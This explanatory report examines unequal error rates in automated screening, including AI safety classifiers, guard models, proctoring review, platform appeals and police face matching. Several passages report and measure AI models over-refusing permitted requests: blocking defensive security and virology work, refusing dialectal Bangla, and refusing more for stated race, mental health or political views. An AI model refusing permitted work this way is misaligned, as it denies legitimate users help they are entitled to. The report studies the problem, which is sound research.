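Anthropic also ran this test without its production classifiers, so the result shows how often the model itself refuses but leaves out the blocks that Fable users are most likely to encounter. A separate test included the classifiers. For that test, Anthropic used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions from real cybersecurity-related ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic does not compare users by country, language or occupation in that test either.

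When Fable 5 launched, patients and virologists were both likely to trigger its biology classifier, which switched them to a weaker model. An update in August 2026 reduced these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork benefited most, while questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The number of false positives fell sharply, but the relative gap between professional biologists and everyone else probably grew.

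Anthropic's false-positive rate would not fully measure this gap. The company counts a block as a false positive only when the blocked content falls outside the topics the classifier is meant to cover. A vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus falls within those topics, so blocking it counts as correct even though the researcher is innocent. Anthropic could therefore reduce its false-positive rate to zero and still block most of a virologist's work.

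### Guard models in other languages

Outside researchers can study screening more easily with open guard models, classifiers that anyone can download and place in front of an AI model. Astroware AI, the developer of one such guard, published error rates by language group in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). The table shows the results for the guard's smaller and larger versions.

| Language group | Harmless requests flagged, small / large | Harmful requests missed, small / large |
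|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% / 16.1% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% / 17.6% | 1.4% / 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% / 17.8% | 2.0% / 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% / 12.7% | 1.0% / 1.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% / 52.6% | 8.7% / 12.0% |
| Indic (such as Hindi) | 68.5% / 60.7% | 5.8% / 9.3% |

The small version flagged about two thirds of harmless requests in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, around three times the English rate. It also missed more harmful requests in those languages, so changing the threshold could not close both gaps. The developer attributes the gaps to limited training data, since these languages had the smallest shares of harmful examples. A shortage of harmful examples could explain the missed requests, but it is less clear why it would make a classifier flag more harmless ones.

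The developer's training data includes many harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. If the test data does too, ordinary users would probably see fewer false flags than the table suggests. On a different set of English tests, the small version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* compares the other languages with that figure in places, which makes the gaps look larger than they are. When both were measured on the same test, Arabic-script languages did about as well as English.

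The developer also reviewed 1,420 of the guard's apparent errors in English and found that many test labels were wrong. Under the developer's own rules, 77% of the harmful requests the guard had apparently missed were harmless, but only 3% of the apparent false positives were harmful. Correcting the labels would therefore do little to lower the guard's measured false-positive rate.

Some systems may block too many harmless requests in a language, while others miss harmful text in it. HaloGuard would block many harmless requests from Hindi speakers if its result for Indic languages holds for Hindi. The Qwen3Guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested on hate speech missed most of the hateful sentences in Hindi written in Latin script. These results are compatible because the tasks and scripts differ, but we can't assume that either guard works in Hindi just because it works in English.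 Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages, though much of the multilingual data behind such models is machine-translated from English. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems in eleven languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system was less accurate than individual native speakers.

Dialect and spelling may also affect who is wrongly blocked within a language. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) reports tests of a guard for Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. Three AI models protected by the guard each refused 73.3% of permitted requests in dialectal or colloquial Bangla. They refused 43% to 47% of permitted requests with errors or other noise. The identical 73.3% rate in three models suggests that the guard, rather than the models, caused the refusals. These percentages are consistent with only about 30 permitted requests of each kind. If so, the true rate for dialectal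 text could be from about 56% to 86%.

### Refusals and stated identity

A model can also refuse a request because of information it has about the user. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, refused some invented users, including younger, female and Asian American ones, more often than others. Later studies find that such effects still exist but vary greatly between models.

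In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models with 15 personas defined by race, gender, religion or disability. Averaged over the models, refusal rates were 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a white one and 4.3% for a man whose race was not given. The choice of model affected refusals far more than the persona did. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. Newer models did not always refuse less, since one Gemma 2 model refused 13% of these requests while the first Gemma models refused almost none. The researchers conclude that earlier research probably overestimated the effect of personas. But they told the models to take on each persona, which is different from a user stating an identity.

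In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether a user's stated identity affects refusals. They gave two open models 2,219 unfinished sentences about race, gender, religion and politics and asked for a one-sentence response. In some requests, the user first described himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the Black user than the white one.

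Haq and Saldías attribute this gap to safety filters that react to words for race, but their data give some reason to doubt this. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were explicit, and the white user received 15 of those, more than anyone else. The other refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Unfinished sentences could cause such responses, though that wouldn't explain why they were more common for a Black user. Dialect alone made little difference. Requests in African American English that didn't mention race led to 116 evasions, compared with 95 for similar requests in standard English and 630 when the user said he was Black.

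Health information can have a larger effect. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports how often models refused harmless tasks they were given to carry out for a user. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them with no information about the user, 38.1% with a generic biography, and 46.0% when the biography also disclosed a mental health condition. The rates for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4%. The generic biography accounted for more than half of each increase, so much of the effect is unrelated to mental health. Still, users who disclose a condition to get more suitable help may get less help.

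Some models also refused questions at different rates depending on the user's apparent political views. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.6% of political questions from users whose biographies suggested conservative views, 1.6 times the rate for users who seemed liberal. Refusal rates in some newer commercial models varied widely by topic. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of questions about abortion and 2.5% of those about Ukraine.

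The wording of a harmless request can lead to a refusal, just as a biography can. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 8B refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" because its answer might seem discriminatory. After the researchers adjusted for how much toxic text mentioned each group, this model's refusal rates differed between groups by at most about 1 percentage point.

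None of these experiments measures how often real users in each group have harmless requests blocked. They use invented biographies, and most test the model alone, without a company's classifiers.

### Verified access

In biology and cybersecurity, the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure fall sharply. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Even a better classifier can't always distinguish defenders from attackers, so companies have started to check users instead.

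Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two programs, one for life scientists and one for security teams, that give vetted users access to more capable models or looser safeguards. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, a developer who applied to the security program, compares it to a similar OpenAI program he had also enrolled in.

Verification keeps many legitimate users from being blocked, but it is easier for people with a recognized employer. Only principal investigators, or their equivalents, at academic or nonprofit institutions can apply for a separate Anthropic subscription plan for scientists, and they can then add members of their labs. If a company used a similar rule to decide who gets looser safeguards, it would exclude independent researchers and students whose supervisors did not apply. Anthropic's descriptions of its programs don't include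 approval rates by country, profession or type of employer, so outsiders can't tell who is left out.

Verifying some users can also make the rest look more suspicious. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model about virology and 10 of them intend harm. If 9,000 innocent researchers get verified access, the 10 malicious users remain in a group of 1,000, and the share who intend harm rises from 0.1% to 1%. A company that blocks all unverified users would then block 990 innocent people instead of 9,990, but each of those 990 would look ten times as risky as before, even though nothing about them had changed.

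Anthropic is working on using "account trust signals" to reduce false positives on its Opus models. If these signals include a long history of ordinary use, new customers will benefit least.

When a company can't verify its users, it may have to block everyone. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the order.

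## Do human review and appeal correct unequal flags?

Human review and appeal, which institutions often cite in response to complaints about unequal flags, remove some mistakes but can also make unequal treatment worse. In experiments on the Duolingo English Test, trained reviewers upheld between 29% and 50% of alerts that researchers had made up, and they upheld more of those against Chinese and Indian test takers than against Western ones. Large online platforms reverse over a third of the decisions that EU users appeal, but users appeal only a small share of decisions, and the published figures don't show which groups those users belong to.

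### From a false flag to a punishment

For an innocent person, the chance of being punished is

P(punished) = f × u × (1 − a),

where f is the false-positive rate, u is the chance that a reviewer upholds a false flag, and a is the chance that an appeal then undoes the punishment. The last of these depends on whether the person appeals at all as well as on whether the appeal succeeds.

The rates at which software flags people, reviewers uphold flags, and appeals undo punishments can each differ by group. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1% of innocent people in each of two groups. Reviewers uphold 30% of these flags in group A and 60% in group B, and appeals undo 50% of the resulting punishments in group A and 20% in group B. After appeals, 0.15% of innocent people in group A and 0.48% in group B remain punished, a ratio of 3.2, even though the software wrongly flagged both groups at the same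 rate.

The differences can also cancel out. If a system wrongly flags members of group B twice as often as members of group A, reviewers can restore equality by upholding false flags against group B half as often as those against group A. This is most likely when reviewers can see what the software got wrong. An instructor who opens the recording of a student marked as missing will see the student sitting at the desk. But a reviewer who doesn't know about a student's disability may be suspicious of the same eye movements that the software flagged, and a teacher checking a flagged essay may have only the text that the detector analyzed.

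### Fake alerts at Duolingo

One model used on the Duolingo English Test analyzes the rhythm of a person's typing for signs of copying from another source. Duolingo estimates that the model flags about 1% of people who aren't copying. A proctor watches the recording and accepts or rejects each alert.

In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), who all work for Duolingo, tested how well this review works by planting fake alerts. In each of two studies, they randomly selected 170 sessions that had triggered no copy-typing alert and in which proctors had found no misconduct. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment could not harm them. Proctors received these sessions as part of their normal work and did not know any of the alerts were fake.

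In the first study, in early 2025, proctors rejected only 50% of the fakes. Their guidelines listed "irregular typing patterns" as a suspicious behavior, so a proctor could confirm an alert based on typing by citing the same typing. In March, Duolingo removed this item from the list, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behavior in the video. In the second study, in July, proctors rejected 71% of the fakes.

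The table shows the results by nationality, where "Western" means American, Canadian or French. The last column multiplies the share of fakes that proctors upheld by 1%, the assumed rate at which the software wrongly flags innocent people in every group.

| Test takers | Fake alerts rejected, old / new guidelines | Innocent people with an upheld alert, old / new |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 68% / 87% | 0.32% / 0.13% |
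| Chinese | 18% / 71% | 0.82% / 0.29% |
| Indian | 40% / 58% | 0.60% / 0.42% |

Under the old guidelines, an innocent Chinese test taker would have been 2.6 times as likely as a Western one to have an alert upheld. In the second study, the risk was lower for every group, and the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups shrank from 0.50 to 0.29 percentage points, so Belzak and colleagues describe decisions as more consistent across groups. But the largest relative gap grew. An innocent Indian test taker would now be 3.2 times as likely as a Western one to have an alert upheld.

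These figures are imprecise, since each nationality group had only 15 to 30 test takers per study. The improvement was statistically significant only for Chinese test takers. The gap between Chinese and Western test takers was significant only in the first study, and the gap between Indian and Western test takers only in the second. The studies also took place about five months apart and used different sessions, so the new guidelines may not explain the whole change.

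Proctors may find the software's own false alerts harder to reject than the fake ones. The fake alerts were placed on sessions in which the software had rated the typing as very unlike copying, whereas typing that triggers a real alert looks suspicious. Proctors may therefore uphold more of the software's false alerts than the table suggests.

### Did the new guidelines let more cheats through?

Proctors also rejected more of the genuine alerts after the change, 13% compared with 9%. Belzak and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between false positives and false negatives, but acknowledge that they could not tell which rejected alerts were correct.

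The figures are also consistent with no additional missed cheating. Suppose proctors never reject a correct alert, and reject genuine alerts that are wrong as often as they reject fake ones. Under the old guidelines, they rejected 50% of fake alerts and 9% of genuine ones, so 18% of the genuine alerts must have been wrong. Under the new guidelines, they rejected 71% and 13%, which again gives 18%. The whole increase in rejected genuine alerts could therefore have come from proctors recognizing more of the wrong ones.

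In that case, out of every 100 genuine alerts, 82 would be correct and 18 false. Proctors would have upheld 9 of the false alerts under the old guidelines and about 5 under the new ones, so the share of upheld alerts that were wrong would have fallen from 10% to 6%. Only a test with confirmed cases of cheating could show whether this happened.

### Why reviewers treated nationalities differently

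About 70% of Duolingo's proctors were based in the Americas or Europe and 13% in Asia, while Chinese and Indian people were among the largest groups of test takers. This may matter because a companion study, *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025), found that proctors were generally less likely to find rule violations among people of similar nationality to their own and more likely to find them among others. The gender and age of test takers and proctors made no apparent difference.

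The companion study also found tentative evidence that proctors showed less of this favoritism with an AI signal than when they relied on their own judgment alone. The large gaps in the fake-alert experiment are consistent with this, because that experiment did not compare decisions with and without an alert, and favoritism could have been even stronger without one.

Reviewers who defer to software can also become more even-handed without becoming more accurate. A proctor who accepted every alert would treat all nationalities alike but correct no mistakes. An institution that reports that its reviewers uphold flags at the same rate for every group should therefore also show that they reject a good share of the false ones.

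Adding reviewers may not close the gap either. Duolingo says it has several proctors make decisions about the same test taker. Suppose two proctors had to agree before upholding an alert, and each decided independently at the rates in the first study. A 1% false-flag rate for both groups would become 0.10% for Western test takers and 0.67% for Chinese ones. Both groups would face fewer false flags than with one proctor, but the ratio between their rates would rise from 2.6 to 6.6, because the second proctor would repeat the first one's bias.

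### Deference that ordinary quality checks miss

The proctors who accepted half of the fakes consistently scored above 90% on Duolingo's accuracy checks, according to ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a talk by Duolingo staff. Proctors can score highly while deferring heavily to the alerts if most of the alerts in a check are correct. In the calculation above, a proctor who accepted every genuine alert would be right 82% of the time.

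An institution can measure deference directly with fake alerts, because it knows that every one of them is wrong. With enough fake alerts, it can also detect differences between groups. The sample-size formula for fairness audits given earlier implies that detecting a gap as large as 13% versus 42% of fakes upheld would take about 33 independent decisions per group, while a gap of 29% versus 35% would take about 940.

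If an institution trains its software on reviewers' decisions, every false flag they uphold also trains the model to treat similar behavior as cheating. ZenML describes a related problem at Duolingo, which had asked proctors a single yes-or-no question about whether headphones were detected. To protect someone wearing a hearing aid, a proctor would answer "no", and the system would record that the model had misread the picture. Duolingo now asks separately whether the model identified the object correctly and whether the person broke a rule.

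The evidence from other kinds of enforcement is thinner. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of content moderation, cites earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on an algorithm's suggestions and their judgments closely matched its output. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), Ugale argues that fraud examiners also give too much weight to risk scores and favor familiar patterns of fraud. If past investigations focused on one group, its members' claims may fit those patterns better. Ugale did not test the argument with an experiment, and no one seems to have repeated Duolingo's test with welfare investigators.

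Often no human reviews a flag before the post is removed. Drecksler (2026) reports from TikTok's own figures that the company removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automated systems without human review. Its moderation staff for the region fell by about 41% in less than two years, to 3,738. For posts that no one reviews before removal, u is 1 in every group, and only an appeal or a later check can correct a mistake.

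The same number of moderators also protects some language communities better than others. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates moderators who review tweets in order of predicted hatefulness and early engagement. About 1,000 moderators greatly reduced people's exposure to hate in German, while a comparable reduction in Arabic took at least ten times as many.

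### How often appeals succeed

Under the Digital Services Act, EU users can complain to the platform and can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million internal appeals since these rules took effect, of which platforms granted 30%.

The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the complaints for which they disclosed an outcome, according to Maynard's tally of their own filings in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The table compares these internal complaints with disputes decided by outside bodies.

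| Who decided | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| All very large platforms that disclosed outcomes | 45.3 million | 39% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| All outside dispute bodies | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | 2,907 | 59% |

The 85% figure probably exaggerates how often platforms were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,000 decisions that the Dublin-based body made from April 2025 to March 2026. In 72% of them, the Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not provided the disputed content. The Centre ruled against the platform in 88% of all decisions, but in 59% of those where it saw the content. The Centre's earlier *Transparency Report* (2025) says that more than three quarters of its first 1,500 decisions overturned the platform,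 but the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that about two thirds of those were default decisions.

About three quarters of the cases behind the 59% figure were complaints about content that a platform had left up, so even that figure does not measure wrongful removals. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of these cases and in 52% of cases about removed content. Many of its reversals therefore corrected failures to remove content.

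Winning a dispute also doesn't guarantee a remedy, because the outside bodies' decisions are not binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body that employs two of the five authors. Complainants eventually got what they asked for in 69% of TikTok cases but in under 7% of cases about Meta's platforms. A successful appeal counts in the product formula only if the platform lifts the punishment.

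### Who appeals and who does not

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million moderation decisions that eight social media platforms reported to an EU database for the second half of 2025. The social platforms in Maynard's data handled about 38 million complaints in the same period, which suggests that users challenge roughly 6% of decisions. The estimate is imprecise because Trujillo and colleagues found inconsistent or incomplete data from every platform, and because some complaints concern posts that platforms left up.

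Outside bodies received only about one dispute for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms had decided. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, says that platforms do too little to tell users about this option. It accepts disputes about content in most languages spoken in the EU, but people must fill in the form in one of seven. Someone whose Romanian post was removed, for example, has to complain in another language. A decision then takes 65 days on average.

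Lithuania and Slovakia are among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person, although the form is in neither country's language, so language is not the only influence. Organized groups may be part of the reason. Three organizations that campaign against hate speech or for online safety, including one in Slovakia, brought over 1,000 of the 2,907 disputes in which the Centre saw the content. A community supported by such an organization can challenge far more decisions than people acting alone.

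People who lose their accounts usually act alone. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, because platforms didn't supply enough material for the rest. It sided with the user in 35% of the disputes it reviewed.

Users can be penalized for complaining. Platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, and Maynard found that YouTube imposed about 1.5 million of them. If reviewers wrongly reject more appeals from one group, its members may also be more likely to be penalized for appealing. None of these sources breaks appeals down by race, religion, disability or dialect, so the size of any such difference is unknown.

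### Why a reversal rate is not a false-positive rate

Error rates for Facebook and Instagram vary widely depending on how they are measured. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, which is close to a false-positive rate because most content is permitted. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 9% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were mistakes. In the EU, the two platforms reversed their decisions in between 30% and 40% of the complaints they resolved in late 2025. The figures cover different periods and regions, but they differ mainly because each has a different denominator: all content, all enforcement actions, or only the decisions that users appealed.

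People who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. If W is the share of removals that are wrong, R is the share of appeals that succeed, and k is how many times likelier wrongly punished users are to appeal than violators, then

R / (1 − R) = k × W / (1 − W),

provided that every appeal concerns a removal and the platform decides it correctly. By this formula, Meta's figures are compatible if wrongly punished users are about four to eight times as likely to appeal.

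A low reversal rate can hide mistakes against people who are less able to appeal. For example, if 9% of removals are wrong and wrongly punished users are 4.3 times as likely to appeal as violators, 30% of appeals succeed. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, only 9% succeed.

Meta avoids this problem by estimating accuracy from samples of enforcement actions, whether or not anyone appealed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label the samples again, sometimes with two reviewers per sample and a third to settle disagreements. The samples cover several languages, but the accuracy figures Meta highlights are global averages. A breakdown by language would show whether removals are mistaken more often in some languages, as long as the people relabeling the samples don't share the original reviewers' biases.

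Without such samples, the number of mistakes can remain very uncertain. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000, which is 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. The number of mistaken bans would be 42,000 if no one else was wrongly banned, but about 1.2 million if the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did.

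## How can error rates be made more equal, and at what cost?

If error rates remain unequal after review and appeal, an institution can change the system itself by setting different thresholds for different groups, raising the threshold for everyone, randomizing some decisions or collecting better evidence. Better evidence is usually the only option that protects innocent people in the worse-treated group without missing more violators or treating another group worse. British police chiefs raised the threshold on their face-matching software in 2024, after tests showed that the software returned wrong matches far more often for Black women than for white men. They reversed the decision the following month because the software was producing fewer leads.

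### One example, four remedies

Suppose a system scores two groups of 100,000 people, and 1% of each group are violators. Violators average a score of 2 in both groups. Innocent people average 0 in group A but 0.5 in group B, because the system counts some harmless behavior in group B as evidence of a violation. Scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 1.

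If t is the threshold, m the average score of innocent people and Φ(x) the share of a standard normal curve below x, then

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t − m), and detection rate = 1 − Φ(t − 2).

With a threshold of 2, the system catches half of the violators in each group but wrongly flags 2.3% of innocent people in group A and 6.7% in group B. The table shows how each remedy changes these rates.

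| Remedy | Innocent people flagged, A / B | Violators caught, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| None (threshold of 2) | 2.3% / 6.7% | 50% / 50% |
| Threshold of 2.5 for group B only | 2.3% / 2.3% | 50% / 31% |
| Threshold of 2.5 for everyone | 0.6% / 2.3% | 31% / 31% |
| Equalized odds | 2.3% / 2.3% | 31% / 31% |
| Better evidence about group B | 2.3% / 2.3% | 50% / 50% |

### Separate thresholds

Raising group B's threshold to 2.5 spares about 4,360 innocent people a flag and lets about 190 more violators go undetected, or about 23 people spared for each additional violator missed. If group B's violators mostly harm other members of group B, as when abuse stays within a community, treating the group's innocent members more fairly also exposes the group to more harm.

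Hardt and colleagues use the term "equal opportunity" for a rule that equalizes only one kind of error. In enforcement, a rule that protects innocent people equally would require equal false-positive rates but let detection rates differ. An institution can always achieve this with one fixed threshold per group if scores vary smoothly.

Equalizing error rates has different effects if an agency has to carry out a fixed number of investigations. To keep the number of flags about the same, it would have to lower group A's threshold to 1.7 and raise group B's to 2.2. It would then flag 4.5% of innocent people in each group, almost twice the original rate in group A. It would catch 62% of violators in group A and 42% in group B.

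Separate thresholds can sometimes equalize error rates without catching fewer violators. If the software added 0.5 to every score in group B, including violators' scores, raising that group's threshold to 2.5 would cancel the error exactly and still catch half of its violators. Hardt and colleagues call the groups' ROC curves "matching" in this case, because the same pairs of error rates are available in each group at different thresholds. In the main example, the software inflates only innocent people's scores. It therefore separates them from violators less well in group B than in group A (the area under the ROC curve is 0.86, compared with 0.92), and changing the threshold can't restore the lost information.

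### A stricter threshold for everyone

Raising the threshold to 2.5 for both groups protects innocent people in both and doesn't require the institution to know anyone's group. The gap in false-positive rates shrinks from 4.4 percentage points to 1.7, but the ratio between the rates grows from 2.9 to 3.7. A critic could therefore cite the ratio to argue that the system had become less fair, while the institution could cite the gap to argue that it had become more fair. The system also misses 190 more violators in each group.

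### Equalized odds by randomizing

Hardt and colleagues' procedure for equalizing both error rates starts with each group's ROC curve. It finds the pairs of error rates that lie on or below every curve, since only those are achievable for all groups, and selects the pair with the lowest expected loss. If a group's curve runs above that point, the procedure randomly mixes two thresholds to bring the group's performance down to it.

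In the example, group A's curve is above group B's everywhere, so group B's curve limits the detection rate that both groups can share. At a false-positive rate of 2.3%, that limit is 31%. Group A could have a detection rate of 50%, so the procedure has to lower group A's rate to match. One way is to flag members of group A who score above 1.69 and then cancel half of those flags at random.

The result is strictly worse than applying a threshold of 2.5 to everyone. The two remedies catch the same share of violators and treat group B identically, but equalized odds flags about 1,640 more innocent people in group A. Philosophers call this leveling down: making a better-off group worse off for the sake of equality, with no benefit to anyone else. A lottery is also hard to defend to the people it affects, because two people with the same score and the same evidence against them can be treated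 differently.

Hardt and colleagues' best argument for requiring equalized odds is that it gives an institution a reason to collect better data about its worst-served group, since its system can perform no better for other groups than it does for that one. This incentive works well for a bank, which loses money when it can't identify good borrowers. In enforcement, much of the harm from a poor system falls on innocent people and on victims, so the institution may feel less pressure to improve it.

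### Better evidence

If engineers can stop the system from misreading group B, innocent members of that group will also have an average score of 0. The original threshold then wrongly flags 2.3% of innocent people in each group and still catches half of the violators. No one is worse off, although the institution has to pay for new data, testing or software. Pleiss and colleagues also favored better data over making one group's scores less informative.

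An audit may not show which remedy is appropriate. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which scores, outcomes and group memberships have the same statistical pattern. In one, the score combines a person's behavior with their group membership, so a correction removes profiling. In the other, the score depends only on something like income, which predicts the outcome directly and differs between groups, so the same correction introduces different treatment by group. No test based on error rates or calibration alone can distinguish these situations, so an auditor also has to know what the inputs mean and how they are related.

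### Reweighting, multicalibration and abstention

Giving innocent members of group B more weight in the training data would teach the model to rely less on the behavior it misreads. This works best if the model has other evidence to use instead. It doesn't guarantee equal error rates on new cases, as Amsterdam found when its model's bias reversed direction in live use.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018. It requires scores to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in many overlapping subgroups at once, such as women, people over 60, and women over 60. An algorithm looks for a subgroup and a range of scores in which the actual share of violators differs from the predicted share, corrects those scores and repeats the search. Each correction makes the scores more accurate overall, so the process eventually ends. The method needs enough reliable data on every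 subgroup and can't correct biased labels.

Multicalibration would correct the misread scores in the example, but it would not equalize the error rates. A raw score of 2 means a 7% chance of a violation in group A but only a 3% chance in group B. Once the scores reflect this, a single threshold of 7% corresponds to a raw score of 2 in group A and about 2.6 in group B. The system then wrongly flags 1.9% of innocent people in group B, a slightly smaller share than in group A, but catches only 28% of group B's violators.

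A system can also send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. Suppose it flags scores above 2.5 automatically and sends scores between 1.5 and 2.5 to reviewers. Reviewers will then examine 6% of innocent people in group A and 14% in group B. The system flags fewer people automatically, but innocent people in group B are still more than twice as likely as those in group A to be examined, and whether they are cleared depends on the reviewers.

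### What newer methods achieve on deepfakes

Deepfake detectors estimate whether a face in an image or video is real or AI-generated. A false positive is a real face that the detector labels fake, which could lead a platform to remove a genuine video. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (Brown and Russell, 2026) cites a test in which one detector made this mistake for 14.0% of women and 7.7% of men.

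Their own method leaves the detector unchanged and adds a small neural network that adjusts its scores. The network receives the detector's score and an embedding of the face, a list of 512 numbers that a separate face-recognition model produces. It learns which kinds of faces the detector tends to score incorrectly, without using race or sex labels. On a large public collection of images, the method was more accurate than the alternatives, both overall and for the worst-served of 14 groups. It also reduced calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, by 73% for one of the two detectors.

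Brown and Russell also tried separate thresholds for known demographic groups or for clusters of similar faces. These thresholds were less accurate on that collection, but they may be more robust when new data differ greatly from the old. The best method avoids the trade-off in the running example because the embedding gives the system information that the original score lacked.

*FairReL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the detector's training instead. It trains only a small part of a pretrained image model, leaving the rest fixed, and penalizes that part for representing real faces differently across demographic groups, and likewise for fake faces. Demographic labels are needed only during training. Compared with the best earlier fairness method, *FairReL* raised the area under the ROC curve by 3.9 percentage points on unfamiliar collections and cut the disparity in false-positive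 rates by 10.2%.

The improvement in accuracy is substantial, but the reduction in disparity is modest. If the 10.2% reduction is relative, a 10-point gap would shrink to about 9 points. Lu and colleagues show that an ordinary detector wrongly labeled real Black women's faces fake over three times as often as real white men's, and cutting that disparity by a tenth would leave most of it in place.

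### Face matching by British police

UK police forces share a database with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Investigators who have a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, can search the database for similar faces. They make about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software returns photographs whose similarity to the picture exceeds a threshold. If the suspect isn't in the database, every photograph the software returns is a false match.

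The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 reference photographs. In 3,914 searches, the person pictured was not in the database. The table's false-positive rate is the share of these searches that returned someone anyway. The last column is the share of people in the database whom the software found at the strictest threshold.

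| Person in the picture | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | Detection at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

News reports often say that the false-positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women, which is the ratio at a threshold of 0.8. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the ratio is very imprecise because the laboratory's margins of error imply that only one white volunteer produced any false match at that threshold. At 0.7, where false matches were common, the rate for Black women was about five times that for white women.

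At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches for any group, but its detection rates became unequal. They fell from about 99% for all three groups at 0.8 to 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the suspect. The burden on each group therefore also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated which groups the top false matches would come from at a threshold of 0.7 if searches followed the demographics of arrests. Black women would account for 1% of searches but 9% of these false matches, and white men for 69% of searches but 29% of the false matches.

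### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, the policing minister told Parliament in a written answer (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September, according to internal documents reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey). The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

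Many of the lost leads may have been wrong. If the test's detection rates held for real searches, the 14% figure would mean that the database contained the suspect in about 15% of searches. At the old threshold, roughly three quarters of the searches that returned a lead would then have returned only the wrong people. But real images are often much worse than the test images, so searches at the higher threshold probably also missed more suspects than they did in the test. The council's decision should have depended on how many of the lost leads were correct, and the published figures don't include that number.

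The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But the Home Office said that at the police's setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where false matches were unequal.

The public learned of the bias in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had heard of it only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

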